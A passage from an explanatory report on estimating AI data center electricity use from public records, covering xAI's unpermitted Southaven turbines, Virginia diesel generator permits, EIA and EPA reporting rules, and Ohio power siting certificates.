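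The state also learned of the 19 turbines late. xAI told MDEQ about them in the week of May 6, about six weeks after the first one arrived. The agency told Rozier that the company was not required to report additions. A records request in mid-April would therefore probably have turned up nothing about the new turbines, although at least six were visible in that week's satellite image.

### Reuters's 59 and the state's 69

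The count of 46 was already out of date by the time it became widely known. On June 11, *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues* (Hardiman, 2026) reported that SELC had filed documents claiming 24 more turbines. With the 33 in the May motion, the total is 57. Pallone reproduced a chart from a company declaration in the case, which puts the fleet at 57 by May 9 and 60 by the end of June.

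On July 14, Reuters reported in *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal air permits. Reuters based its own count on emails between the consultant and the state, which it had obtained through a records request.

The total of 59 covers more than one site. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that at least 57 of the turbines were in Southaven and the other two were at a site that Reuters could not identify. The Southaven figure matched the one for May 9, more than two months earlier. By the time Reuters published, the company's own court exhibit showed 60, and the state counted 69 before the end of the month.

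xAI did not respond to Reuters. Its last public figure was 27, from January, so the company was running about twice as many turbines as it had publicly acknowledged. It had, however, given the court a much higher number in June, in the declaration that Pallone cites. xAI publicly acknowledged all 69 on the day it signed the state's order, in xAI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026).

Reuters also used the emails to estimate pollution, since they included manufacturers' emissions data for 32 of the 59 turbines, 30 of them in Southaven. Reuters calculated that those 30 could emit close to 2,500 tons of NOx a year if they ran continuously at 80 percent of capacity. The NAACP's figure for the 33 turbines on site in April is almost the same, but the two estimates cover different machines and assume different loads. The Reuters estimate is not a total for the Southaven plant because it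 leaves out about half of it.

The plant's capacity grew faster than the number of turbines. The 27 turbines in the winter inventory averaged about 18 MW each. The company later reported a capacity of at least 1,445 MW for 60 turbines, an average of at least 24 MW. Scientific American reports about 1,775 MW for the 69 on site in July. Multiplying 69 by the winter average would give about 1,265 MW, roughly 500 MW below the reported figure.

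Taken at face value, the last two totals imply that the nine turbines added after June averaged about 37 MW, more than any turbine in the winter inventory. xAI may have switched to a larger model, or the two totals may be based on different ratings for the same turbines, as happened in the consultant's emails the previous autumn.

Counting the turbines in overhead images had also become harder. According to Scientific American, at least 27 of the plant's 41 permanent turbines were under construction at the same address by July. With the 69 temporary turbines, as many as 96 could have appeared in a single image. An analyst would have had to distinguish turbines that xAI had been running for months from those that might not start until the following year.

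### How long each count took to become public

The table lists each count by the date the turbines were on site. The last column gives the date by which the public could learn of the count.

| On site | Turbines | MW | Evidence | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memphis** | | | | |
| August 2024 | At least 18 | About 100, possibly 137 | Satellite images and a view from the property line (Memphis Community Against Pollution) | August 26, 2024 |
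| April 2025 | 35 | Not given | Aerial photographs (SELC) | April 2025, when xAI had applied for 15 |
| July 2025 | 15 permitted; at least 24 on site | 247 permitted | County permit; satellite image | July 2025 |
| **Southaven** | | | | |
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | 39 or 49.5 | Consultant's emails (NAACP) | February 13, 2026 |
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 354 or 400.5 | Consultant's emails, later confirmed by a flight (NAACP) | February 13, 2026, after noise complaints in November |
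| Early January 2026 | 27 | 495 | Consultant's emails and aerial images (NAACP) | January 2026 for the number; February 13 for models and ratings |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Not given | Satellite image (NAACP) | May 6, 2026 |
| May 2, 2026 | 46 | Not given | State agency and consultant's emails (Rozier) | Mid-May 2026 |
| May 9, 2026 | 57 | Not given | Court documents (Hardiman; Pallone) | June 11, 2026 |
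| June 2026 | 60 | At least 1,445 | Company's court exhibit (Pallone) | July 13, 2026 |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 | State count and order (Scientific American) | July 30, 2026 |

Reuters's total of 59 is not in the table because it combines Southaven with the unidentified site.

The longest delay was for the first turbines in Southaven, which arrived on August 1, 2025. SELC identifies noise complaints that November as the first public sign that turbines were running there. By then xAI was using all 18. The NAACP's letter listing the models and ratings came out in February 2026, six and a half months after the first turbines arrived. In it, the NAACP wrote that neither the company nor the state had announced anything about the plant or its emissions.

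After the NAACP sued in April 2026, new turbines generally became public knowledge within two to five weeks. Both sides were filing evidence with the court, and reporters regularly asked the state for its latest count. Pallone thought the lawsuits over pollution and noise were among the few sources of information about how the company was operating. Without a lawsuit, neighbors of an unpermitted plant might wait much longer for the same facts.

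The state published a draft permit for the permanent turbines at Southaven on January 16, 2026, so residents could learn their number and models almost two months before xAI had permission to build them. If the temporary turbines had gone through the same process, the equivalent notice would have come before August 1, 2025, when the first three arrived. Later additions would also have needed approval, so the fleet could not have grown from 27 to 57 turbines in under seven weeks without public notice.

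A permit would also have created a dated record of each stage of the plant, because owners in Mississippi may not start running equipment until they certify to the state's Permit Board that they have built it.

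## Diesel backup permits in Virginia

Most data centers in Virginia take their power from the grid, but nearly every large one has an air permit because it keeps diesel generators on site for outages. These generators are usually 2 to 3 MW each, so a data center with a 60 MW load needs at least 20 of them. *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*, a consultant's presentation (Barnes, 2025), also lists smaller generators for lighting and security.

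A single diesel generator could pollute enough to need strict review in Northern Virginia. Without exhaust treatment, a 2.75 MW unit can release about 53 pounds of nitrogen oxides (NOx) an hour, or 234 tons if it runs all year. According to the *Emergency Generator Air Permit Guidelines* (2025) from the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues the permits, the major source threshold is 100 tons a year in Northern Virginia, which has long violated the federal ozone standard, and 250 tons elsewhere in the state.

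Owners therefore usually seek synthetic minor permits, which limit fuel or running hours. In the consultants' webinar *Data Center Air Permitting in Virginia*, Sadler and Olt (2026) say that processing usually takes four to six months and the fee is $4,240.

### The state's list of permits

DEQ has published a list of data center permits since November 2024. The September 8, 2026 version, Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), has about 195 entries. Each gives the site's name, registration and application number, date of issue, permit type, city or county, and DEQ regional office. All but eight are construction permits for minor sources.

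More than 50 entries name Amazon. Others name companies that few people would recognize, such as Nova Mango Farms LLC, and the list has no column for the tenant. It also mixes huge cloud campuses with the data centers of Visa, Freddie Mac and a hospital group. Some sites appear more than once (Visa has four permits), so there are fewer sites than permits.

The list has no generator counts, capacities or emission limits, so a reader has to open each permit to find them. It also leaves out pending applications, but Sadler and Olt point to two state websites that track them.

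Statewide totals come from outside groups, and they vary. In late 2025 Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a local conservation group, put the number of generators in Virginia at about 9,000. The group's later article *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* gives more than 13,000, but that figure counts permitted units, some of which may not exist yet.

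### A full permit: Vantage VA2

Virginia DEQ (2023) issued a permit for Vantage's VA2 data center in Sterling, Loudoun County. It covers 49 emergency gensets and two black-start gensets, all 2.75 MW Caterpillar 3516E models, and the eight 16.5 MW gas turbines that power the site until it gets a grid connection. The turbines make VA2 unusual, but they can also be used to check any estimate based on the gensets.

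The permit limits the gensets in several ways.

| What the permit limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Scheduled maintenance and testing | 29 hours a year for each genset |
| Running for all purposes | 500 hours a year for each emergency genset |
| Diesel for all 51 gensets | 685,325 gallons in any 365 days |
| NOx from gensets and turbines together | 95 tons in any 365 days |
| Time of day for scheduled tests | None from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., May through September |

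If Vantage ran all 51 gensets at full load, it would use up its diesel allowance in about 70 hours, well before reaching the 500-hour limit. The permit uses an emission factor of 0.277 pounds of NOx per gallon, so burning all 685,325 gallons would release about 95 tons. Each genset may emit up to 53.48 pounds of NOx an hour, which corresponds to burning about 193 gallons an hour.

The turbines also use up part of the NOx limit. If all eight ran all year at their permitted rate, they would emit about 49 tons. That would leave 46 tons for the gensets, or about 33 hours at full load.

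Vantage has to test 10 of the 51 gensets soon after they start, in three one-hour runs at 90 percent of capacity or more. The test reports include electrical output and fuel use. Every genset must also have an hour meter and a fuel meter, and Vantage has to log the date, length and reason for each run. It must keep these logs on site for five years and show them to inspectors, but the permit does not require sending them to DEQ.

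For each building or construction phase, Vantage must tell the agency when it began installing generators and when it first ran them, and give their serial numbers. These notices can help an outsider work out when each part of a campus got its backup power.

The permit also requires Vantage to record each turbine's load at least every 15 minutes. When the site runs only on turbines, adding up their readings gives nearly the same information as a utility meter, but these records stay on site too.

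### Estimating the load from the gensets

An estimate of VA2's load starts with the gensets that can power the site in an outage. This excludes the two black-start gensets, which are permitted only to start the turbines, apart from testing and training. The other 49 can supply 49 × 2.75 MW, or about 135 MW.

The next step is to subtract the spares. According to Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025), most data centers use an "n+2" design, meaning they have two more gensets than they need. If VA2 has two spares in total, the remaining 47 gensets can carry 129 MW. If its gensets are in five groups with two spares each, the remaining 39 can carry 107 MW. The permit does not describe the grouping, so a reasonable estimate of the peak load is 107 to 129 MW, including cooling and losses.

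The turbines' running hours suggest a lower average. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA)* (2026) reports that they ran for a combined 47,768 hours in 2025, the equivalent of about 5.5 turbines running all year. Those would generate 90 MW at full output, but turbines often run below that, so the true average was probably lower. Some of the gap is expected because backup has to cover the busiest hour, and the developer may have sized it for computers that had not arrived yet.

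(The same assessment dates the turbines' normal operation from April 2024. Cleanview has VA2 running entirely on turbines since September 2025, so anyone who used that date as the start of on-site power would be about 17 months late.)

The critic's column *data centers’ diesel generators are a top concern for Virginians* (Main, 2026) counts more than 4,000 diesel generators in Northern Virginia with over 11 GW of combined capacity, which is more than the data centers use.

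Phased construction can make an estimate too low or too high. DEQ first permitted nine gensets at VA2, in April 2023, and an estimate based on that permit alone would have been 25 MW at most. Five months later the permit covered all 49. The estimate is too high when a developer gets a permit for a whole campus and then builds only part of it. A Virginia permit lapses if construction does not begin within 18 months, unless DEQ grants an extension.

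One registration can also cover several buildings. An Amazon entry on the state's list has seven building codes. The Gainesville Crossing campus has a single permit for five buildings, each owned by a different company, according to Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Permit to Construct and Operate*. Dividing the total by the number of buildings gives only a rough figure for each.

In other cases, one company has separate permits for neighboring sites. DEQ generally treats data centers with a common owner as one source if their property lines are less than an eighth of a mile apart, and as separate sources if they are at least a quarter of a mile apart. It decides cases in between individually. Vantage's VA3 is across the road from VA2 but has its own registration, so a search for one registration would miss the other.

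The method works worst at some of the largest AI campuses, where the diesel gensets cover only a fraction of the load. The 80 diesel gensets in the permit filings for OpenAI's Abilene campus, at 2.75 MW each, would supply 220 MW. That is less than a fifth of the 1.2 GW its developers advertised, so an estimate from the diesel gensets alone would be far too low. A company training an AI model can save its progress and resume after an outage, so it may back up little more than cooling, storage and networks. The gas turbines at Abilene may also provide backup.

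### Permitted and actual emissions

Data centers in Northern Virginia emit far less than their permits allow. *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026), a Virginia Commonwealth University study, used DEQ data to compare actual and permitted emissions at 138 data centers. Actual emissions were about 4 to 7 percent of the permitted total, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*. Some sites reached 30 percent or more. The region's data centers more than doubled their NOx emissions between 2015 and 2023.

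If every data center in Northern Virginia emitted as much NOx as its permit allows, data centers would account for a third of the region's NOx from all sources, including cars. A study by the state legislature's research staff, as reported in Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*, put the worst case at 9,000 tons, or half of what all sources in the region typically emit now. The two results are consistent, because 9,000 tons added to the current total would be a third of the new total.

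VCU News also reports that most data centers run their generators about 5 percent of the time. That is hard to believe, because 5 percent of a year is about 440 hours, and VA2's diesel allowance would last only 70 hours at full load. The figure may be the share of permitted emissions. DEQ's example testing schedule allows each genset 33 hours a year, and the agency says testing and maintenance cause most of the emissions at most sites.

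VA2 emitted 44.7 tons of NOx in 2025, or 47 percent of its limit, according to Virginia DEQ. Its diesel generators emitted 17.7 tons of this, or about 40 percent. At the permit's emission rate, they burned about 128,000 gallons of diesel, enough to run each one at full load for 13 hours. They would have generated less than 1 percent of the site's electricity.

DEQ published these figures to rebut a health study that the Piedmont Environmental Council had commissioned. The study assumed that VA2 emitted the most its permit allowed, which for NOx was about twice the actual figure for 2025. The council replied that the two reports address different questions. The study's assumption is still a fair way to show what the state has allowed, and Vantage could legally emit that much in a later year.

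Virginia's new tax on data centers' electricity could also provide data on actual use. The tax took effect on July 1, 2026, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and covers some of the electricity that data centers generate themselves, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia budget creates new electricity consumption tax* (2026). The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, the tax on an average load of about 6.2 GW. Individual tax returns will probably stay confidential, but the statewide revenue would show how much taxed electricity data centers use.

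### What counts as an emergency

Federal and Virginia rules define emergency use differently. EPA lets emergency generators run without limit when the power fails, and for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. Up to 50 of those 100 hours can go to certain non-emergency uses. Virginia caps total running time at 500 hours a year and allows no non-emergency use. When the regional grid operator declares an emergency, Virginia counts running a generator in response as emergency use, but EPA does not.

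Virginia DEQ explains that the two definitions also serve different purposes. EPA uses its definition to decide which engines need exhaust treatment. Tier 2 engines, which have none, can serve as emergency generators, while non-emergency generators generally have to meet the stricter Tier 4 standard. Virginia's definition is meant to protect the air around each site.

In Virginia, an emergency must result from "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable events" beyond the owner's control. DEQ long held that a planned outage did not qualify, because the utility announces it in advance. On September 30, 2025, DEQ proposed guidance that would let a planned outage count as an emergency if the utility gave 14 days' notice or less. National Law Review's *What Data Center Developers Need to Know* (2025) notes that the agency would still decide case by case.

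Data center companies supported the change. Utilities plan more than 100 transmission upgrades in Virginia, partly to supply data centers, and often have to disconnect a line to work on it. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that its members need continuous power. DEQ told Inside Climate News that each site would still have to meet its emission limits.

Opponents objected to the pollution and the procedure. Planned outages could last for days or weeks, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality should not loosen rules* (2025). Patrick Fanning of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation argued that advance notice is meant to let a company plan for an outage. Tyler Demetriou of the Southern Environmental Law Center said DEQ could change the definition of an emergency only through a formal rulemaking.

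The guidance does not raise any site's annual limit, as DEQ says, but most sites emit so little of what their permits allow that they could run their generators many times as much and still comply. Most operators told the legislature's researchers they had had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours. A planned outage of several days would add far more running time than those outages did.

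A long outage can also use up most of a site's yearly allowance. After a substation fire in the summer of 2025, some Loudoun County data centers ran on diesel for four or five days, according to county supervisor Mike Turner. At a 90 MW load, a site with VA2's diesel allowance would use all of it in about four and a half days.

The proposal drew 411 comments on the state's website and took effect on January 3, 2026, according to Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026). Main writes that the comments overwhelmingly opposed the proposal and that DEQ finished the change two weeks before Governor Glenn Youngkin left office.

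The guidance also creates a record of generator use. Trinity Consultants' *VDEQ Proposes Guidance Document Clarifying When Emergency Generators Are Allowed to Operate* (2025) explains that the proposal requires an operator to tell DEQ which gensets it plans to run, and their capacities, within 24 hours of getting notice from the utility. If the outage lasts more than a day, the operator must report hours and fuel use daily. While the gensets power the whole site, their fuel use shows its load. VA2's gensets burn about 70 gallons per MWh, so a report of 150,000 gallons in a day would mean an average load of about 89 MW.

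Grid emergencies can also produce records. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy allowed the regional grid operator, PJM, to ask data centers to run their generators. In September PJM asked the department for another emergency order. PJM Interconnection's *Exhibit A* (2026), which accompanied the request, lists seven diesel sites in Ashburn and Gainesville, Virginia, with a total of about 128 MW. They appear to be data centers, but the exhibit gives only short codes for their names. One is "VA2", a 10.9 MW site in Ashburn that is different from Vantage's VA2.

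### The 2026 law and the rush to beat it

Virginia's 2026 legislature passed House Bill 507, which requires cleaner generators at data centers. As introduced by Delegate John McAuliff, the bill would also have made batteries the first choice for backup and limited diesel generators to 500 hours a year. Only the requirement for cleaner generators became law, according to Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax*.

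The law applies to permit applications submitted on or after July 1, 2026. DEQ may issue a permit only if the emission limit for each genset is at least as strict as the level a "Tier 4 equivalent" unit can achieve. Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026) defines such a unit as a genset with SCR for NOx, an oxidation catalyst for carbon monoxide and a filter for soot, or equivalent controls.

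The NOx limit drops from 6 grams per horsepower-hour to 0.6. VA2's gensets have 4,043-horsepower engines, so their limit of 53.48 pounds an hour matches the old standard. The new standard would allow about 5.3 pounds an hour.

The law covers any new application, including one to expand an existing site, although the Governor's office describes it as a requirement for "all future data center projects". Owners do not have to retrofit gensets that already had permits. In May, Sadler and Olt wrote that DEQ was still deciding what would happen when an owner modified the permit for older gensets.

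DEQ had been working on its own similar standard. Its draft exempted generators that served only as second or third backups or did not power servers, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* (2026). The draft also let applicants argue for weaker controls if their costs were exceptionally high. The final guidance took effect on April 9, the day after the governor signed the law. The law has neither exception, and Sadler and Olt say it takes precedence where it differs from the guidance.

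Developers filed 19 applications under the old standard that spring, nearly two-thirds of them in the last two weeks of June. Oil & Gas Watch obtained the applications through a records request and reported in *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law* (2026) that they cover 2.8 GW of generators. Seven applications, totaling nearly 1.8 GW, were for new campuses, and the other 12 were for expansions. Vantage asked for 187 more generators at VA3 alone.

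As in Texas, the annual NOx figures are a poor guide to the size of these sites. The last column of the table shows how long all the gensets could run at full load if they emitted as much NOx per MWh as VA2's.

| Site | Gensets | Capacity (MW) | NOx (tons a year) | Hours at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAIO, Appomattox County | 280 | 840 | 96 | 12 |
| Google Project Raspberry, Botetourt County | 129 | 349 | 99 | 29 |
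| Vantage VA2 (2023 permit) | 51 | 140 | 95 | 70 |

AVAIO's gensets have six times the capacity of VA2's, yet the two sites' NOx figures are almost the same. Both new campuses are outside Northern Virginia, so they could emit up to 250 tons before facing the strictest federal review. But at 100 tons they would need a federal operating permit and a more demanding state permit, which requires air modeling and public comment. Running the gensets only twelve hours a year would leave little time for testing, let alone an outage, so AVAIO probably plans to put SCR on at least some of them even without the new law.

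Google's application for Project Skye in Chesterfield County, filed on June 30, covers 21 gensets for one building on a site that could eventually have four buildings. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the site's gensets could emit 53 pounds of NOx an hour. That is almost the same as the old limit for a single 2.75 MW genset, so the figure may be per genset, in which case the total for 21 could be about 1,100 pounds an hour.

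The 2.8 GW is also a poor forecast of new data center load because it includes spare generators and, like the rush of permits in Texas, may include generators that developers will never install.

### When a genset is more than backup

A data center could run the same diesel engine for a few hours of testing a year or use it as a regular source of power. How much the engine may run depends on the permit's class and on how quickly the engine's emissions would reach the annual limit.

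In Virginia, a Tier II emergency generator may run only in emergencies and for testing, maintenance and training, while a non-emergency generator may run for any purpose. Virginia DEQ (2023) issued a permit for non-emergency generators to a data center in Ashburn, and Sierra Club's *Looser Rules, Dirtier Air* (2026) counts about 1,937 such generators at data centers statewide. Sierra Club says these have no time limits, but they must stay within their sites' annual emission limits.

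Those limits can be strict. The table shows how long 135 MW of generators could run at full output before emitting 100 tons of NOx, based on Virginia DEQ's typical emission rates.

| Generator | NOx (pounds per MWh) | Time to reach 100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Tier II diesel | 18 | 82 hours |
| Tier 4 diesel, or Tier II with SCR | 1.8 | 823 hours |
| Gas engine with exhaust treatment | 0.3–1.5 | 990–4,900 hours |
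| Gas turbine with SCR | 0.1 | More than a year |

Tier 4 gensets can therefore run ten times as long as Tier II gensets for the same emissions, but at a site this size they would still reach the minor source threshold in about five weeks, so they could not be the main supply under a minor source permit. Gas turbines with SCR could run all year without reaching it, so VA2 can use turbines for its regular power and still count as a minor source.

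Until July 2026, a non-emergency permit suggested that the owner was willing to pay for SCR to run its gensets outside emergencies. Such permits will soon be weaker evidence of this. All new gensets now need the same controls, so Trinity expects most owners to request non-emergency permits, even if they only want more freedom for testing.

The fuel limit is a better guide to how much an owner may want to run its gensets. VA2's allowance is about 13,400 gallons a year for each genset, or 70 hours at full load. Main describes an Amazon permit that allows ten million gallons for 173 gensets, or about 57,800 gallons each. That is enough for roughly 300 hours if they burn fuel as fast as VA2's. Burning all ten million gallons in Tier II engines would release nearly 1,400 tons of NOx, so Amazon must be counting on exhaust treatment.

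According to Sadler and Olt, Virginia exempts portable gensets from these limits if they stay less than 12 months, so a data center could rent them for a long planned outage without changing its permit. The exemption covers any number of gensets, whether they provide backup or regular power.

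## Power plant reports, siting certificates and equipment purchases

Air permits mostly set out what a generator may do, while other filings record what its owner has built, bought or burned. The most useful are the federal power plant forms, on which operators report actual fuel use and output. Operators of plants with no grid connection generally don't have to file these forms, but state siting certificates cover some of those plants. Securities filings sometimes disclose turbine purchases before anyone has seen the turbines.

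### The federal energy forms

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects data on individual power plants through three main forms. Form EIA-860 lists each generator with its location, capacity and status. Form EIA-860M updates that list every month. Form EIA-923 covers plant operations, including fuel burned and electricity generated.

EIA's instructions for Form 860 require an existing plant to file if its generators total at least 1 MW and either the generators or the facility that houses them is connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. This is narrower than EIA's description of the form as a census of generators of 1 MW or more. Form 923 has the same size and grid-connection requirements.

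The size test applies to the whole plant, so Meta's site in El Paso would pass it even though each of its engines is smaller than 1 MW. But it would fail the grid test during its first five years, when it is planned to run off-grid.

xAI's two sites appear to fall on opposite sides of the rule. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 MW of grid power at Colossus 1, along with about 198 MW of turbines, which matches the 12 turbines in the county's April notice. The owner of those turbines should therefore file. Cleanview lists no grid power at Colossus 2, which had about 1,300 MW of turbines in May. If the Southaven plant has no grid connection either, the largest operating behind-the-meter plant in the country is exempt. It may still have one, because the permanent turbines have no black-start engines and might need grid power to start.

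At Abilene, the 10 turbines that Crusoe completed in January 2026 run alongside a partial grid connection, so they should be on EIA's forms. Meta's gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, have no grid connection, but Cleanview notes that other buildings on the same campus do. Whether the plants belong on the forms depends on whether "the facility" means the gas plant or the campus. An off-grid plant can therefore exist without appearing in EIA's data.

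The forms also differ in how quickly they record changes. Owners submit the annual Form 860 between the start of January and the end of February, according to Catalyst Cooperative, which republishes the data. A generator that starts in March may therefore not be reported as operating on that form until almost a year later, and EIA takes longer still to publish the data. The monthly form is much faster. EIA (2025) uses it to track new generators due to start within the next 12 months, while the annual form includes some plants up to ten years before they open.

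Form 923 is the closest substitute for a meter. If a plant reported 900,000 dekatherms of gas and 90,000 MWh of electricity for a 30-day month, a reader could calculate its heat rate as 10,000 Btu per kWh and its average output as 125 MW, without estimating either. Plants not owned by utilities also report once a year how much electricity they bought and how much they used themselves. For a data center with both a gas plant and a grid connection, adding the two figures would give most of its total consumption.

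According to EIA, only a sample of plants reports monthly, and the rest report once a year. An annual total gives the average load but doesn't show when the load grew. That timing matters at a site like Southaven, where the number of turbines more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

Diesel backup generators at a grid-connected data center also belong on Form 860 if they total 1 MW or more, but EIA wrote in March that many are missing, partly because they run so seldom. EIA plans to fill the gap with state permit records through Form EIA-860S. According to comments from the attorneys general of Maine and other states (Maine Attorney General, 2026), EIA had begun asking some state agencies for lists of permit holders by February 9, two days before it requested emergency approval. Until EIA has those records, the Virginia permits are a better source on diesel backup than the federal data.

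EIA's planned mandatory survey of data centers could eventually fill more of the gap, but the agency was not due to start developing it until its first two pilots ended in late September, according to the Institute for Energy Research.

### EPA's hourly data and greenhouse gas reports

Operators of large power plants send EPA hourly data from continuous monitors every quarter, including each unit's electrical output, heat input and emissions. EPA posts the data online. If a data center took all its power from such a plant, adding up the units' electrical output would give the data center's load for every hour of the year.

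Few of the plants built for AI data centers clearly have to report. Most plants report because they fall under the Acid Rain Program, which generally covers new units that serve a generator of more than 25 MW and make electricity for sale. The Memphis turbines produce about 16.5 MW each, so they are too small. The first 10 turbines at Abilene average 36 MW, which is large enough, but the program may not cover them if the company that runs them uses all the electricity itself.

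Reporting duties may differ when a separate company supplies the power. Williams, a pipeline company, is building the New Albany plants to supply Meta under a 10-year agreement. The federal definition of a sale does not require the power to pass through the grid, so Williams could have to report hourly data for any generator there above 25 MW, even if EIA's forms do not cover the plants.

EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has much broader coverage. It applies to facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, whether or not they connect to the grid or sell electricity. At a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh, a gas plant would reach that threshold if it averaged a little over 5 MW over the year. The reports give annual emissions, which can be converted to average output in the same way as the carbon dioxide figure in a permit application.

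They would be especially useful at Abilene, where they could show whether the first 10 turbines are only backup, as Crusoe says. Reported emissions close to the 1.6 million tons in the permits would mean that the turbines ran almost continuously.

The program excludes emergency generators and portable equipment. Equipment does not count as portable if it is attached to a foundation or exceeds the same 12-month limit that applies to nonroad engines. xAI could try to use the portable equipment exclusion for the Southaven turbines, and the argument would depend on much the same facts as the dispute over its air permits.

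In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for most industries, including power plants, with 2024 as the last year of data. The program would then miss nearly every plant discussed here. The main exception is xAI's first generators in Memphis, which ran in 2024, but they were also on trailers.

| Record | Who must report | Main data | Frequency | Off-grid plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-860 | Grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more | Generators, capacity, status | Yearly | Generally exempt |
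| EIA-860M | Owners of generators that are new or due within 12 months | Start dates and changes | Monthly | Generally exempt |
| EIA-923 | Grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more | Fuel use and generation | Monthly for a sample, yearly for the rest | Generally exempt |
| EPA hourly data | Mainly units above 25 MW that make power for sale | Output, heat input, emissions | Hourly figures, filed quarterly | Covered only if they sell power |
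| EPA greenhouse gas reports | Facilities emitting 25,000 metric tons or more | Annual emissions | Yearly; EPA has proposed to end most reporting | Covered, except portable and emergency units |

### Ohio's siting certificates

Ohio requires a certificate from its Power Siting Board before anyone builds a power plant of 50 MW or more. The board also reviews plants that will never connect to the grid, so its files cover some projects that the federal forms may miss.

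By late June 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board had approved five gas plants for data centers in New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, with a total capacity of 986 MW. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* lists them along with two more still in the pre-application phase.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Data center company | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 | Meta | Under construction |
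| Socrates North | 200 | Meta | Under construction |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 | Meta | Approved |
| PowerConneX I | 120 | EdgeConneX | Under construction |
| PowerConneX II | 216 | EdgeConneX | Under construction |
| PowerConneX III | 430 | EdgeConneX | Pre-application |
| Neo | 500 | Not named | Pre-application |

The board is more open about customers than most air agencies. Williams builds the Socrates plants through a subsidiary called Will-Power OH, and the electricity goes to Sidecat, LLC. When the board approved the first plant, it identified Sidecat as an affiliate of Meta, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). The list is less helpful for the PowerConneX plants, because EdgeConneX rents data centers to other companies and its name does not show whose computers will use the power.

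The board's announcements also give the size of each site, but size is a poor guide to capacity. Socrates South has 200 MW on 20 acres of a 740-acre campus. PowerConneX II has 216 MW on 8 acres, according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB approves construction of Licking County behind-the-meter power plant*. Socrates the Younger has 250 MW on 109 acres.

Socrates the Younger will also have 116 MW of batteries to absorb swings in demand and cover unplanned outages. These don't add to the plant's 250 MW, because they only store what the generators make. Batteries can be missing from the paperwork. Thomas found no permits for batteries at Socrates North and South, but satellite images showed storage containers near the generators, and Cleanview estimates their capacity at 173 MW.

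An approval gives a rough start date for construction. The Ohio Power Siting Board approved Socrates South in June 2025, and its *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025) announced the approval of Socrates North that September. Cleanview expected both plants to be complete in the third quarter of 2026, up to 15 months after the first approval. At a similar pace, Socrates the Younger would be ready in the fall of 2027.

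Satellite images can then show how far construction has progressed. At the first PowerConneX plant, 18 of the 32 gas engines were visible in May. If all the engines are the same size, those 18 account for about 68 MW of the certified 120 MW.

The standard application starts with a pre-application process, as Luikart and Hernandez explain in *Power Siting Board Certification Process* (2025), a brief for Ohio legislators. The public learned about PowerConneX III and Neo through this process before either had a certificate. PowerConneX III would also need a new gas pipeline, 24 miles long and 24 inches in diameter, so its developer will have to submit a second set of filings.

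Some plants can get approval faster. Thomas writes that a 2025 law, House Bill 15, created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice, hearing or required consultation with local officials. The Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB Report Certificate and Conditions* (2025) gives an example of a short review, for a fuel cell project in Franklin County. The developer filed a "letter of notification", and the project was to be approved automatically on September 22, 2025, unless the board suspended the case. After a suspension, the board would have had 90 days to decide.

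The case number shows which kind of application a developer filed. The fuel cell and Socrates the Younger cases end in "BLN", for a letter of notification, while the PowerConneX II case ends in "BGN", for a full application. A letter of notification gets a shorter review, but its file can still contain details about the project. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) reports that the board attached 36 conditions to Socrates the Younger, and the project's online case file includes maps of the area. But residents may learn of a plant reviewed this way only after the board has approved it.

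The board's records also help identify stalled plans. At the November 2025 meeting where it approved PowerConneX II 7–0, the Ohio Power Siting Board (2025) dealt with a request to withdraw the application for the Millersport Energy Center. This appears to be the 1.3 GW plant for a Vantage campus that, according to Thomas, will need a new application. Anyone relying only on the original filing would still count the plant.

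Texas has no equivalent board for power plants, so there is no siting certificate for Abilene. Companies that generate electricity to sell at wholesale must register with the state's Public Utility Commission and give the location of their plants. The commission's rules also provide for registering self-generators, which make power mainly for their own use. These registrations can help identify who owns a plant, but they contain much less about its equipment than an air permit does.

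### SpaceX's turbine purchases

While xAI was a private company, it did not have to disclose its turbines publicly to investors. That changed after SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and prepared to sell shares to the public, because a company going public must disclose large commitments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, regardless of how many megawatts they involve.

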